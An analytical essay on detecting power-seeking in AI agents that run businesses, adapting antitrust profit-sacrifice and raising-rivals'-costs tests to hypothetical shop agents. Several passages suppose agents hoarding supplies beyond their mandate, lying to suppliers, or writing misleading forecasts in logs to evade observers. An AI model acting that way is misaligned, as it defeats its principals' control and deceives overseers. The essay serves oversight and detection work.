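# Detecting power-seeking in AI agents that sacrifice profit for control

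## The inference from forgone profit to a wish for control

A firm sacrifices profit when it passes up money it could have earned in the ordinary course of business. Antitrust economists sometimes treat this as evidence of motive, because a firm that knowingly gives up money presumably expects something in return, which may be the removal of a rival. AI systems now run some businesses, and a number of AI researchers worry that such systems will gather more control than their owners intended. Forgone profit might be evidence of that too. Nobody seems to have published an established test of this kind for AI agents, so anyone arguing for one has to combine the logic of sacrifice from antitrust economics with the grounds for suspicion from the literature on AI risk.

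In a made-up example, an AI agent runs a small grocery, and a local beekeeper sells honey to both the grocery and a rival shop across the street. In an ordinary season the agent would buy 400 jars at $9, sell them at $14 and make $2,000. This season it pays the beekeeper $12,000 for the entire stock of 1,000 jars, or $12 a jar, which leaves the rival with no honey to sell. Even with heavy discounting, the grocery can take in at most $10,500 from that much honey, so it loses at least $1,500. Since it could have made $2,000, the profit sacrifice is at least $3,500.

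An observer who knows only this much can conclude little. The agent may have misjudged demand. It may have expected a bad harvest next year and stocked up, since honey keeps. It may have overpaid to help a struggling supplier stay in business. Or it may have bought the honey to leave its rival with none to sell, in which case the observer would still need to find out why the agent wanted that, and on whose behalf.

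Antitrust economists call the suspicious version of this story predatory buying. In *Predatory Pricing* (2022), a collection of articles from Antitrust Chronicle, Alderman and Blair discuss a lawsuit in which a lumber company, Ross-Simmons, accused the much larger Weyerhaeuser of predatory buying. At least one AI agent already manages a business. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, an agent that manages a store in San Francisco and dismissed an employee who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts.

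### Agents, mandates and instrumental goals

An AI economic agent is an AI system that buys, sells, sets prices or signs contracts with little supervision on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives an example of the instructions that developers have in mind: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent has to work out the rest, including whom to deal with and on what terms.

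An agent's mandate is what its principal has told it to achieve, within what limits and by when. Mandates can leave a lot unspecified. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes Mona, an agent that the AI safety startup Andon Labs put in charge of a Stockholm café with a budget of $21,000. Mona's instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and try to figure out the operational details by itself, with nothing about buying up a neighborhood's bread.

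The usual reason to expect an agent with such an ordinary task to pursue control is that control can be an instrumental goal, pursued as a means to something else, rather than a terminal goal, pursued for itself. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means are useful for almost any terminal goal, so many intelligent agents with different goals will probably pursue them. Money, materials and computing power help an agent whether it aims to sell honey or calculate digits of pi. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Most people file their tax returns, though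 few feel a drive to, because filing keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

The instrumental convergence thesis is weaker for an agent running a shop than for the superintelligent systems that Bostrom mostly had in mind. He allowed that acquiring resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to do it, and that the same may be true for agents competing with others of similar power. Both conditions apply to the grocery agent. The thesis therefore gives a reason to watch the agent, but little basis for predicting that it will try to control the honey supply.

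The main attraction of profit sacrifice as evidence is that it helps show how much an agent values control. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and notes that even this agent could go on acquiring resources without end, to check and recheck its count, if it gave up nothing by doing so. Its behavior would reveal almost nothing about how much it valued the resources. An agent that gives up $3,500 for control of the honey reveals more, provided it knew how much it was giving up. This argument extends Bostrom's point, which was not about detection.

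### Why antitrust law needs the distinction

Antitrust law restricts how firms may gain and keep market power, meaning the ability to raise prices or shut out competitors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law in the United States alongside the Justice Department, explains that a firm may lawfully win a monopoly through better products or business skill, but may break the law if it does so through exclusionary acts. The FTC's examples of such acts include exclusive supply agreements and predatory pricing, which means pricing low to drive out a rival. Both routes hurt rivals, and they can be hard to tell apart from outside. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, a 2008 report that the department withdrew the next year, quotes Judge Easterbrook's remark that "competitive and exclusionary conduct look alike". A court that is too lenient leaves a monopoly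 in place, while one that is too severe deters firms from the price cuts and new products that customers want. Profit sacrifice appeals to economists as a way to sort the cases because a better product is normally profitable whether or not the rival survives, unlike conduct that is profitable only if the rival fails.

### Four premises

To get from the grocery's loss to the conclusion that its agent seeks control it should not have, an observer needs four premises.

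1. The observer can measure the profit that the agent gave up.
2. Control over rivals or inputs explains the loss better than error, investment or generosity does.
3. Seeking that control goes beyond the agent's mandate.
4. An inference that economists built for firms also holds for AI agents.

Antitrust writers have argued for decades about two of the premises, those concerning measurement and competing explanations. The other two, concerning mandates and the move from firms to AI agents, become pressing only when the suspect is an AI system working for somebody else. No source seems to set out all four together.

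The sacrifice is easy to measure in the honey example because we are told what an ordinary season looks like. A real observer would have to estimate how many jars the grocery could have sold, at what price and over how long a period. The size of the sacrifice depends on the baseline chosen. Compared with a season of selling no honey at all, the agent gave up $1,500. Courts have the same difficulty with firms. *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2019) observes that authorities routinely ask whether a firm gave up current profit to earn more after a rival's exit, but have not settled on a clear standard for which sacrifices are illegitimate.

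An observer who has measured an agent's forgone profit cannot infer that the agent wanted control just because it must have had some reason to take the loss. Kaplow (2018), in *Recoupment and Predatory Pricing Analysis*, points out that if a firm does everything for profit, then every costly thing it does has to pay off later, including hiring and building. The need for a later payoff therefore does not distinguish predation from other business decisions. A low introductory price for a new product, for example, also loses money at first. Kaplow proposes listing the competing explanations at the start and asking how likely the evidence would be under each. For firms, these include an investment in promotion or in learning to produce at lower cost, a price that merely matched competitors' and involved no sacrifice, a botched attempt at predation, and a gift to customers, which Kaplow thinks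 economists should rule out.

Investment complicates the inference because a single act can both build a firm's own business and exclude a rival. Besanko and his coauthors study industries in which each sale gives a firm experience and so lowers its future costs. A firm that prices aggressively has one motive to build its own advantage and another to deny experience to its rival. Their model separates the two motives mathematically, then isolates the part of each that works by making the rival's exit more likely. They concede that there is much latitude in where to draw the line between predation and competition. The grocery agent's purchase could combine the same two motives. Buying a thousand jars might make the shop known as the place for local honey, and it would also keep the rival from gaining that reputation.

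For AI agents, error is the default explanation for forgone profit. Assuming that firms maximize profit leaves little room for blunders, but AI shopkeepers make many. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of staff, along with 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. According to Landymore, an Andon Labs staff member told the Associated Press that the likely cause was limited memory, because Mona had no record of an order once it dropped out of the text the model could take in. The glove order is not evidence of a plan to control the glove market. The losses continued after the opening months. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days and that the cost of running the AI model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

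Kaplow's likelihood ratio shows how much this matters. It is the probability of the evidence if the act was harmful divided by its probability if the act was benign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one shop agent in 100 seeks control over rivals, that such an agent makes a purchase like the honey deal in 30% of seasons, and that an agent with no such aim does so by mistake in 3%. The likelihood ratio is 10, and the purchase raises the probability that this agent seeks control from 1% to about 9%. If agents with no such aim were as forgetful as Mona and made such purchases in 15% of seasons, the ratio would fall to 2 and the probability to about 2%. The probability could rise again if the agent overpaid season after season, and only for goods its rival cannot get elsewhere, because bad memory is a less likely explanation for that than for overpaying for gloves.

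The premise about the mandate raises a problem familiar to lawyers from the offense of monopolization, which the Supreme Court defined partly by the "willful acquisition or maintenance" of monopoly power. Francis, in *Making Sense of Monopolization*, objects that this definition makes no sense, since virtually every business willfully tries to win share from its competitors. An instruction to make a profit is similarly loose. It plainly warrants some pursuit of control, such as a standing contract with a good baker. Hadfield and Koh compare the instructions and rewards that shape an AI agent to an incomplete contract, which cannot provide for every case in advance. A mandate has the same kind of gaps, so an observer has to judge what the principal would have approved in a case it does not cover. Sometimes the time limit settles the question. If the grocery's lease ends in the autumn and the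 owner means to close, control over next year's honey is of no use to the owner, and the agent should not have paid for it.

The inference is most open to doubt when it is applied to AI agents rather than firms. Economists assume that a firm wants profit, so when it loses money, they look for the later profit that would explain the loss. With an AI agent, the goal itself is in question. Hadfield and Koh write that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite experiments in which language models chose much as textbook economic agents would, and other work that challenges the idea that the models have stable preferences. If an agent's preferences shift from one week to the next, a single costly purchase is poor evidence of a lasting aim.

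Joe Carlsmith's essay on when AI systems would have reason to seek power sets out conditions that an observer could check before inferring a motive from a loss. The agent must choose its actions by planning, and its plans must include the option of seeking control. It must care about outcomes over a long enough period to gain control and then use it. The attempt must also look better to the agent than its best ordinary alternative, after accounting for the chance of failure, the consequences of failure, and any aversion to the steps involved. An agent that plans only to the end of the week would gain little from cutting off a rival's honey supply for a year, so in its case the same $3,500 loss would suggest a mistake.

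### What "power-seeking" can mean

Even if all four premises hold, "the agent sought control" can describe three different situations, and a loss of profit counts differently as evidence for each.

The agent may seek control because control serves the profit goal it was given. It buys the honey so that the rival's customers will come to the grocery and stay, and the owner will earn more next year than the honey cost. Antitrust economists look for this case, and a loss can help to reveal it if later earnings could plausibly repay the loss (called recoupment). The conduct may be unlawful, but the agent is serving the owner's financial interest, and whether it has exceeded its mandate depends on what the owner would accept.

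The agent may instead seek control by means the principal did not permit. For example, it might get the honey by falsely telling the beekeeper that the rival is about to go bankrupt. Its goal may still be the owner's profit. The wrong is that it broke a limit, and a loss is almost no evidence of that, because lying to a supplier can be profitable. An observer would learn more by comparing the agent's messages with its instructions than by studying its accounts.

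Finally, the agent may seek control to serve a goal the principal never assigned. Its training may have left it with a tendency to accumulate stock and suppliers whether or not they earn anything. Carlsmith is concerned with power that AI systems seek in "problematic and unintended ways", a phrase that covers both this case and the use of forbidden means. Forgone profit is most informative about an unassigned goal, because the agent is then spending the principal's money on something the principal does not want.

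Kaplow describes how US courts reason about predatory pricing: if a firm could not have expected to earn back its losses, it was presumably not engaged in predation. For an AI agent, the lack of any prospect of recovering its losses is evidence only against the hypothesis that it sought control to make money for its owner. The agent may still have made an error or pursued a goal of its own. Applying the courts' rule unchanged would therefore clear the agents that most deserve further scrutiny.

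The absence of a loss does not rule out a wish for control either. The Monopolization and Dominance Handbook's *Monopolizing Conduct* notes that, according to many commentators, some serious violations cost the monopolist little and may be profitable immediately. If the beekeeper had agreed to sell only to the grocery, with the usual 400 jars at the usual $9 each, the rival would still have run short and the agent would have made its usual $2,000.

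## Profit sacrifice and how it is measured

A profit sacrifice is the benchmark profit, which an actor could have earned from its best ordinary course of action, minus the profit from the course it chose. The $3,500 that the grocery gave up on honey is one such difference. The shop's accounts include the profit it made, but an observer has to estimate the benchmark because the shop didn't take that course. Whether there was a sacrifice at all can depend on the estimate.

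Suppose a firm makes a product for $4 a unit. At a price of $7, it sells 100 units and earns $300 in profit. At $6, it sells 120 units and earns $240. By charging $6, the firm sacrifices $60 in profit, even though it still earns $2 on every unit.

Now suppose a rival opens nearby. At $7 the firm would sell only 70 units and earn $210, while at $6 it would sell 110 and earn $220. Charging $6 is now the more profitable choice, but an observer who used last year's $300 as the benchmark would report a sacrifice of $80. In *Exclusionary Conduct, Effect on Consumers, and the Flawed Profit-Sacrifice Standard*, Salop (2006) warns that if courts compare a former monopolist's price cut with the price it charged before it had competition, every ordinary response to a new competitor will look like a sacrifice.

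### Profit if the rival stays

In *An Economic Definition of Predation* (1981), Ordover and Willig proposed setting the benchmark by comparing the firm's options as though the rival would survive whatever the firm did. They defined a firm's response to a rival as predatory if the firm gives up part of the profit it could earn "under competitive circumstances, were the rival to remain viable", in order to drive the rival out and earn extra monopoly profit.

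In the quoted phrase, "competitive circumstances" excludes profit that the firm could have made only by competing less aggressively with the newcomer. An incumbent could often earn more by cutting its output to keep prices high for both firms, but declining to do so is not a sacrifice in Ordover and Willig's sense. "Were the rival to remain viable" means that the observer assumes a rival that could keep producing without new start-up costs, even if the real one has closed.

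In their numerical example, two firms each take an action that drives out a rival. The figures are present values, which include future profits, discounted because they arrive later.

| | Chosen act, if the rival stayed | Alternative act, if the rival stayed | Chosen act, once the rival leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 105 | 110 |
| Firm B | 100 | 95 | 110 |

Firm A is a predator. If the rival had stayed, the alternative would have earned Firm A 5 more than the act it chose, so the act is worthwhile only because the rival exits. Firm B would have done the same thing whether or not the rival survived, and the rival's failure is a by-product. Both firms end up with 110, which is more than either would have made from the alternative. Nobody could distinguish the two firms by their accounts, because Firm A's sacrifice of 5 appears only when its two options are compared under the assumption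 that the rival stayed.

Ordover and Willig did not think courts could fill in a table like this directly. They offered the definition as a general standard for deriving more practical tests, and they wanted courts to look at the market first. If the market has many other sellers, or if new firms can enter or a failed firm can return at little cost, a firm gains nothing by driving out one rival, so there is no motive to look for.

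### Two tests and a case on which they disagree

Ordover and Willig's definition covers only conduct that may drive an existing rival out of the market. It does not cover the honey purchase, because the rival shop loses a product but stays open. Later writers use two broader tests and often treat them as one. The U.S. Department of Justice distinguished them in its 2008 report, since withdrawn.

To apply the profit-sacrifice test, an observer compares the short-run profit from a firm's conduct with the profit from the most profitable available alternative that would have excluded rivals less. If that alternative would have earned more, the firm may have given up profit to exclude rivals.

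Under the no-economic-sense test, conduct is exclusionary only if it would make no economic sense without its tendency to eliminate competition (Werden 2006). Melamed (2005), in *Exclusionary Conduct Under the Antitrust Laws*, defends much the same test, which he confusingly calls the "sacrifice test". He would weigh every cost the firm incurs because of the conduct, including opportunity costs, against the firm's cost savings and its revenue from extra sales and better quality. He leaves out whatever the firm gains by charging higher prices once its rivals are weaker.

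A firm's conduct can fail this test even if its profit never falls. In an example of Salop's, a dominant firm earns $700 and considers a step that would drive out its only rival and raise its profit to $900. If the step left the rival unharmed, the firm would earn only $600, which is $100 less than it earns now, so the step fails the test.

Changing the honey example shows the disagreement. Suppose the beekeeper had asked $10,499 for all 1,000 jars, the grocery had sold them for $10,500, and none of that revenue depended on the rival having no honey. The purchase would have earned $1. Buying the usual 400 jars would have earned $2,000 and left honey for the rival, so the agent sacrificed $1,999 and fails the profit-sacrifice test. But the purchase passes a common version of the no-economic-sense test, which requires only some profit apart from exclusion. It would probably fail Melamed's version,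 since the forgone $2,000 is an opportunity cost.

The Justice Department made the same objection, that a firm could do enormous harm to competition and escape liability because the conduct itself earned a $1 profit. The department had once urged the Supreme Court to adopt the no-economic-sense test, and Pate, a former head of its antitrust division, defended it. By 2008 the department thought the test useful for some conduct but unsuitable as the only test. It rejected the profit-sacrifice test altogether, partly because a plaintiff with hindsight can always think of a more profitable alternative, perhaps one the defendant never considered. In *General Standards for Exclusionary Conduct*, a staff paper for the FTC, Grimm (2008) also concluded that none of the proposed tests could serve as a single rule for every kind of conduct.

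The department's complaint about hindsight is even stronger for an AI agent. An agent that orders 3,000 rubber gloves for a small café earns less than it could nearly every day, so an observer who flagged every shortfall would flag it almost constantly. The any-profit version of the no-economic-sense test would raise fewer false alarms, but it would miss the $1,999 that the grocery's owner lost. A sensible compromise is to measure the whole shortfall and compare it with the agent's usual shortfall on purchases that affect no rival. No antitrust source proposes this, because courts generally assume that firms do not blunder on such a scale.

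### Comparing price with cost

Courts usually compare the price a firm charged with some measure of its costs, and seldom try to work out its most profitable price. This approach goes back to Areeda and Turner's 1975 paper, *Predatory Pricing and Related Practices under Section 2 of the Sherman Act*. They argued that predation requires a "temporary sacrifice of net revenues in the expectation of greater future gains", and they compared prices with costs to identify that sacrifice.

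In principle, the relevant cost is marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. A firm that sells a unit for less than it cost to make would have been better off not making it. Since accounts rarely record marginal cost, Areeda and Turner proposed average variable cost as a substitute. This is the sum of the costs that rise with output, such as ingredients and hourly wages, divided by the number of units. If the price is below average variable cost, the firm would lose less in the short run by shutting down.

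Average avoidable cost includes some costs that average variable cost leaves out. It is the amount the firm would have saved by not producing a particular batch, divided by the number of units in the batch. Suppose a baker rents a second oven for $500 to make 1,000 extra loaves, spends $1 per loaf on flour and labor, and sells them for $1.20 each. The price is above the average variable cost of $1. But the baker would also have saved the rent by not making the extra loaves, so the average avoidable cost is $1.50 and the baker lost $300 on the batch.

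Edlin (2018), in the Yale Law Journal essay *Predatory Pricing*, argues that no single measure of cost is right, because the purpose of comparing price with cost is to find a sacrifice, and several measures can do that. He would let a plaintiff use any of four: marginal cost, average variable cost, and two forms of average incremental cost. Average incremental cost is the cost of an identifiable increase in output divided by the number of extra units. Only one of the two forms includes the revenue that the firm loses on its existing sales when it cuts its price.

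In the opening example, the $6 price is above both marginal cost and average variable cost, which are $4. It is also above the narrower form of incremental cost, because the 20 sales gained by cutting the price from $7 cost $80 to make, or $4 each. The broader form also counts the $1 the firm gives up on each of the 100 customers who would have paid $7. That extra $100 raises the incremental cost to $180, or $9 a unit. At $6, the firm therefore loses $3 on each of the 20 extra units, for a total sacrifice of $60.

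Edlin calls most price-cost tests one-sided. A price below marginal cost proves a sacrifice, but a price above it doesn't rule one out, because a firm with market power can give up a great deal of profit without selling below cost. Only the comparison that includes lost revenue can both prove and rule out a sacrifice, but it needs the most data and a clearly identifiable increase in output. Edlin thinks a federal appeals court was wrong to refuse to count lost revenue in a case against American Airlines.

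Melamed would not count it either. The $100 went from the firm to its customers, who are better off, and used up no flour or labor. He sees no reason for antitrust law to treat a transfer to customers as waste. He adds that the most profitable price depends on how competitors respond, so firms have trouble identifying it in advance and courts have trouble even afterwards.

Melamed's argument about waste is a good reason not to punish firms for cutting prices, but it does not help identify an AI agent's motive. The $100 came out of the owner's profit. An agent that knowingly gave it up had some reason to, whether or not customers benefited, so an observer interested in motive should count it. Melamed's point about uncertainty does apply to AI agents. If the agent could not have known that $7 was the better price, the $60 is evidence only of a bad guess.

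### Innocent sacrifices

The hardest cases for the first premise, about measurement, are those in which a firm loses money now for reasons unrelated to weakening a rival. Ordover and Willig's definition suggests adding up the firm's profits over the long run, still assuming that the rival stays. If the act pays for itself on that assumption, the firm has not sacrificed anything.

An introductory offer is the easiest case. A new café sells its first 500 coffees at $2 off and gives up $1,000. If 50 of the people who try it become regulars, each worth $40 in profit over the next year, the offer brings in $2,000. The café breaks even with 25 regulars, so the observer only has to judge whether 25 was a realistic hope, which is much easier than forecasting the exact number.

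When firms learn by doing, as in the industries that Besanko and his coauthors study, producing more now lowers their costs later. Suppose a unit costs $4 to make today, but making it will save $1 on later units. Its real cost is $3, so a price of $3.50 is profitable even though the accounts show a 50-cent loss. Researchers have reported thousands of learning curves in widely different industries, according to a review that Edlin cites, but the amount of learning varies from case to case. An observer therefore cannot estimate the saving from another industry's figures, and in this example, underestimating it by more than 50 cents would make a profitable investment look like a sacrifice.

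Networks cause a deeper problem. A messaging service or payment system becomes more useful to each user as others join, so a firm may reasonably give it away at first. But in some of these markets, everyone ends up on the same network. Calculating long-run profits as if the rival would stay then makes little sense, because one of the two was always going to lose. Salop reports that Werden would not apply the no-economic-sense test where competition will inevitably leave a single survivor and firms may need aggressive tactics to be that survivor. Salop worries that many monopolists would claim to be in such a market.

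Scholars disagree about whether the profit-sacrifice test should apply to research at all. Ordover and Willig argued that even a better product can be predatory if the firm could recover its development costs only by driving out a rival. *Debunking Predatory Innovation*, a reply to them, calls their proposal "flawed in theory and unworkable in practice". In Salop's example, a firm invests in new technology that cuts its unit cost from $20 to $5. It lowers its price from $50 to $30, and a smaller competitor with costs of $40 has to close. If the firm could foresee that the investment would pay off only after the competitor closed and prices went back up, the investment fails the test, even though customers may have had years of lower prices. Werden would exempt new products and cost-cutting investments from the test. Salop thinks this makes the test circular, because a court would already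 need to know which conduct was legitimate.

Suppose the agent in the honey example was stockpiling against a shortage. It paid $12 a jar because it thought there was an even chance of a failed harvest next year, which would raise the beekeeper's price from $9 to $18. The expected price next year is then $13.50. A jar bought now and stored for 50 cents costs $12.50, so each jar that the grocery will need next year saves it $1 on average. If the harvest is good, the same jar will have cost the grocery $3.50 more than it needed to pay, and an observer who looks only at that result will mistake a reasonable bet for a profit sacrifice.

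Salop and Werden both want courts to judge conduct by what the firm could have foreseen at the time. Salop gives the example of someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 99%. The decision was correct even if it stays dry. In the honey example, the test should use the beekeeper's price next year as the agent could have estimated it when it signed the contract. If nothing available to the agent suggested a price above $12.50, the shortage does not explain the purchase.

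The premise therefore holds more often for some innocent explanations than for others. An observer can check the break-even points of introductory offers and stockpiles against ordinary business data. Learning and research depend on future savings that even the firm may be unable to estimate roughly. If a network market has room for only one firm, the benchmark may be undefined.

### Salop's case against the test, and Melamed's reply

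Salop mainly objects to profit-sacrifice tests because antitrust law exists to protect consumers, and what a firm would have earned in a hypothetical market is a poor guide to whether consumers were harmed. He thinks courts should ask directly whether the firm's conduct was likely to leave consumers worse off.

One of his examples concerns a dominant firm that sells 500 units at $60 each. Each unit costs $50 to make, so the firm earns $5,000. It pays the suppliers of a critical input $3,000 to stop selling to its closest competitor. The competitor has to cut back, and the firm can then sell 600 units at $100, for a profit of $27,000 after the payment. Had the price stayed at $60, the 100 extra sales would have added only $1,000 in profit and the firm would have been $2,000 worse off, so the payment correctly fails the test.

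Now suppose the suppliers will accept $500. Customers still pay $100, so the harm to them is the same. But at the old price, the 100 extra sales would have covered the payment with $500 to spare. The firm passes the test if those sales count as legitimate, but it won them by cutting off a competitor's supply. Salop finds no agreement among the test's supporters on whether such sales should count, and he expects opposing experts to dispute it in every case.

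The payment is also profitable from the start. In predatory pricing as economists usually describe it, the firm loses money for a while and earns it back later, so an observer can at least look for the period of losses. Here the competitor's costs rise as soon as the suppliers stop selling to it, and the firm can raise its price immediately, so its accounts would show no such period.

Some ways of excluding competitors cost almost nothing. Salop mentions threats, misleading advertising, and an oil company that did not tell regulators about its patent application. In *Sacrifice, Extreme Sacrifice, And No Economic Sense*, slides prepared for a government hearing, Edlin describes exclusion with a negative cost. A firm that would have to pay a fee to dump surplus dynamite saves the fee by using the dynamite to blow up a competitor's plant.

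A firm can also exclude a rival by responding to competition in the way that earns it the most profit. Edlin imagines a monopolist with costs of $2 a unit that charges $10. A rival with costs of $5 enters, and the monopolist cuts its price to $4.99 and keeps every customer. Once the rival has entered, $4.99 is the monopolist's most profitable price. Other potential entrants expect the same response, so the monopolist can keep charging $10 as long as nobody with lower costs appears.

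In 2004 Edlin tried something similar in a real market. Bepress, a company he had co-founded, offered universities a cheaper alternative to the Social Science Research Network's email announcements of new papers. Academics preferred the network's announcements because other academics already used them. The network matched bepress's price for any customer who considered switching, and bepress soon gave up. This is one anecdote, told by the losing side, but it shows how a firm with an advantage can drive out a rival without obviously sacrificing profit.

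Melamed accepts that the test will miss some harmful conduct, but argues that weighing harms against benefits across a whole market is less workable. To obey a balancing rule, a firm would have to predict its rivals' costs, their chances of innovating, and who might enter the market later. He compares antitrust rules to speed limits. Driving above the limit is not always harmful, but drivers can tell whether they are doing it. He also observes that courts that say they balance harms and benefits usually avoid doing so, and condemn only conduct that seems to make no business sense except as a way to exclude rivals.

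Melamed has three replies to the objection that exclusion can cost a firm nothing. First, the test is mainly about where a firm's benefit comes from, and someone who damages a rival's property benefits only from the damage. Second, conduct with no legitimate benefit needs no elaborate test. Third, nearly all wrongdoing involves some sacrifice, if only the effort of planning and hiding it. Edlin's dynamite example is a problem for most of this, because the saved dump fee is a real benefit that does not depend on the competitor's ruin. Melamed can still reply that courts can condemn blowing up a factory without examining the firm's accounts, which is surely right but gives up on the test for that case.

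Salop responds to the argument about workability by pointing out that Melamed's test requires a firm to forecast its profit in a world where its conduct does not weaken its rivals, which firms don't do in ordinary business planning. They do forecast the price they will actually charge and how much customers will value the product, which is most of what Salop's own test requires. If courts are worried about condemning innocent firms, Salop thinks they should demand stronger proof of harm.

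The two disagree about what should make conduct illegal, but someone investigating an AI agent does not have to settle that. Salop himself says that a profit sacrifice may be useful as one type of evidence of anticompetitive purpose. In his supplier example, however, the firm gains the same control over its market whether it pays $3,000 or $500. The size of a sacrifice reflects what control cost, so a small one may mean only that control was cheap.

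Salop's argument about mixed motives matters more for the inference. Under Melamed's test, a firm with both a legitimate and an exclusionary reason for an act is not liable if the legitimate reason alone would have been enough. Salop replies that the exclusionary reason alone might have been enough too. By the same logic, one could say that the firm had a legitimate purpose only if the act would have been unprofitable without its legitimate benefits. If the grocery agent would have bought all the honey either to prepare for a shortage or to keep it from the rival, a profit calculation cannot show which reason motivated it.

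### When the actor is software

These papers concern firms run by people, whose reasoning courts piece together from documents and testimony. None covers a decision-maker that an investigator can restart. Applying their tests to AI agents therefore extends the original work, and it eases some measurement problems more than others.

Logs help most with the problem of hindsight. If the owner keeps the agent's messages, forecasts and calculations, an observer may be able to look up what harvest the agent expected when it agreed to pay $12 a jar, whereas a court would have to ask what a reasonable buyer could have foreseen. The logs also help with the Justice Department's worry about options that the defendant never considered. If the agent calculated a $2,000 profit on 400 jars and then bought 1,000, it cannot have overlooked the ordinary course. If buying 400 jars appears nowhere in the logs,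 the agent may well have overlooked it.

The owner can use reruns to test what the agent would do if the rival were going to survive. The owner restores the agent to its state before the purchase, changes one fact so that the rival has its own beehives, and checks whether the agent still buys the entire stock. This takes many reruns, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. If the agent keeps buying all the honey when the rival cannot be harmed, it had a sufficient reason unconnected with the rival, even if harming the rival was also a motive.

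The benchmark profit depends on how many jars customers would have bought at $14 and how the rival would have responded. The owner can restart the agent but cannot rerun the town's market to find out. A simulated market can produce estimates, but they depend on its designer's assumptions about customers. Real trials are better where they are possible. A shop agent could vary its prices from week to week and record the sales, which would give an observer a decent estimate of demand for products that people buy often. This would not work for honey bought once a year from a single beekeeper. If nobody knows how much a firm will learn from making its next thousand units, an observer cannot find that out from logs either.

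Logs can also be misleading. A model's written reasoning may leave out what produced its choice, and an agent seeking control that expected people to read its logs would have an incentive to write a forecast of bad harvests. An observer should check whether the agent consulted anything about the weather or the bees before making the forecast, and whether it makes similar forecasts for other goods. An agent that predicts equal shortages of honey, flour and eggs may just be overcautious, but the agent deserves a closer look if it predicts shortages only of goods its rival cannot get elsewhere.

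## Controlling inputs to weaken rivals

Suppose an AI agent runs an ice cream shop, and the shop and its rival both buy cream from the only dairy nearby. If the agent persuades the dairy to stop serving the rival, the rival has to order from a dairy two hours away, and each tub of ice cream costs it $1 more to make. The rival raises its price and sells less, and some of its customers move to the agent's shop. The agent also gains some control over the price of ice cream, because it can charge all its customers more now that the alternative is more expensive.

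Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for weakening competitors by making it more expensive for them to operate. When a firm does this by denying rivals a supply they need, or offering it only on worse terms, economists call it input foreclosure. Hviid and Olczak cite Oliver Williamson's 1968 article on wage bargaining as one of the earliest examples of raising rivals' costs. A large firm that relies on machines may welcome a higher wage for the whole industry because smaller competitors that rely on workers will suffer more.

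*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) works out when such a strategy is profitable. The model has one large firm and many small competitors, each of which keeps producing until one more unit would cost more than it sells for. Suppose that for every $1 the price rises, customers buy 10 fewer units and the small firms together make 30 more. The large firm then raises the small firms' costs by $2 per unit. If the price rises by $1.50, customers buy 15 fewer units. The small firms are 50 cents worse off per unit, so they make 15 fewer. The large firm can therefore sell as much as before, at $1.50 more per unit.

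In general, the price at which the large firm can sell its old output rises by the increase in its rivals' marginal cost times s / (s + d). Here s is the change in the small firms' output when the price changes by $1, and d is the change in customers' purchases. In the example, the price rises by $2 × 30/40 = $1.50. The strategy is profitable if the large firm's own average cost rises by less than the price, so the firm can gain even when its own production becomes more expensive. If customers can easily switch to another product, d is large and the price rises very little.

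None of this requires the rivals to close, and the large firm doesn't need more cash than its rivals, though it might in a price war. In one of Salop and Scheffman's examples, a mandatory product standard keeps competitors out and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

### When control of a supply matters

Controlling an input often doesn't weaken rivals. In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) imagine that one of 25 makers of wooden matches gets two suppliers of paper clips to stop selling to a competitor. The competitor can buy paper clips elsewhere or use staples. Even if its costs went up, 23 other firms would still make wooden matches, and customers could switch to paper matches.

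Krattenmaker and Salop propose that courts ask whether a firm's conduct unavoidably and significantly raises its competitors' costs and, if so, whether the firm can then raise its own price above the competitive level. US courts had often stopped well short of this, worrying about any contract that took a large part of a supply off the market. Critics replied that such a contract may also take a buyer off the market. Suppose ten dairies serve ten ice cream shops of the same size. If one dairy promises all its cream to one shop, that shop stops buying from the others, leaving nine dairies for the other nine shops.

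Krattenmaker and Salop think the critics are often right, but not always. The other shops may have lost their cheapest source of cream, or may have to bid against one another for what is left. The dairies under contract may have agreed to charge them more. Or there may be so few uncommitted dairies that those dairies can raise their prices together. In the extreme case, a manufacturer signs exclusive contracts with every retailer but one, and the last retailer can charge the manufacturer's competitors as much as they are able to pay.

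An observer can estimate the size of the effect. In one example, a shoe manufacturer with 10% of the industry's sales buys a chain with 30% of the industry's retail capacity and closes it to other manufacturers. The others used to have access to 90% of retail capacity, since the manufacturer used the other 10%. They now have access to 70%, a drop of 22%. On some simple assumptions, including that nobody can open more shops, Krattenmaker and Salop estimate that the price of retailing rises by the same 22%. If retailing makes up 40% of the cost of selling shoes, the other manufacturers' total costs rise by about 9%. If it makes up only 10%, their costs rise by about 2%, and they may barely notice.

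New supply can end the advantage an agent gains by controlling an input. If a farmer near the ice cream shops can start selling cream within a month, the advantage lasts a month. If a new dairy needs permits and two years of construction, the advantage could outlast the agent's contract with its owner.

The agent's gain also depends on which of the rival's costs go up. If cream gets more expensive, each tub costs more to make, so the rival has a reason to raise its price right away. If rent goes up instead, the rival's most profitable price stays the same, and the agent gains nothing unless the rival closes or gives up plans to expand.

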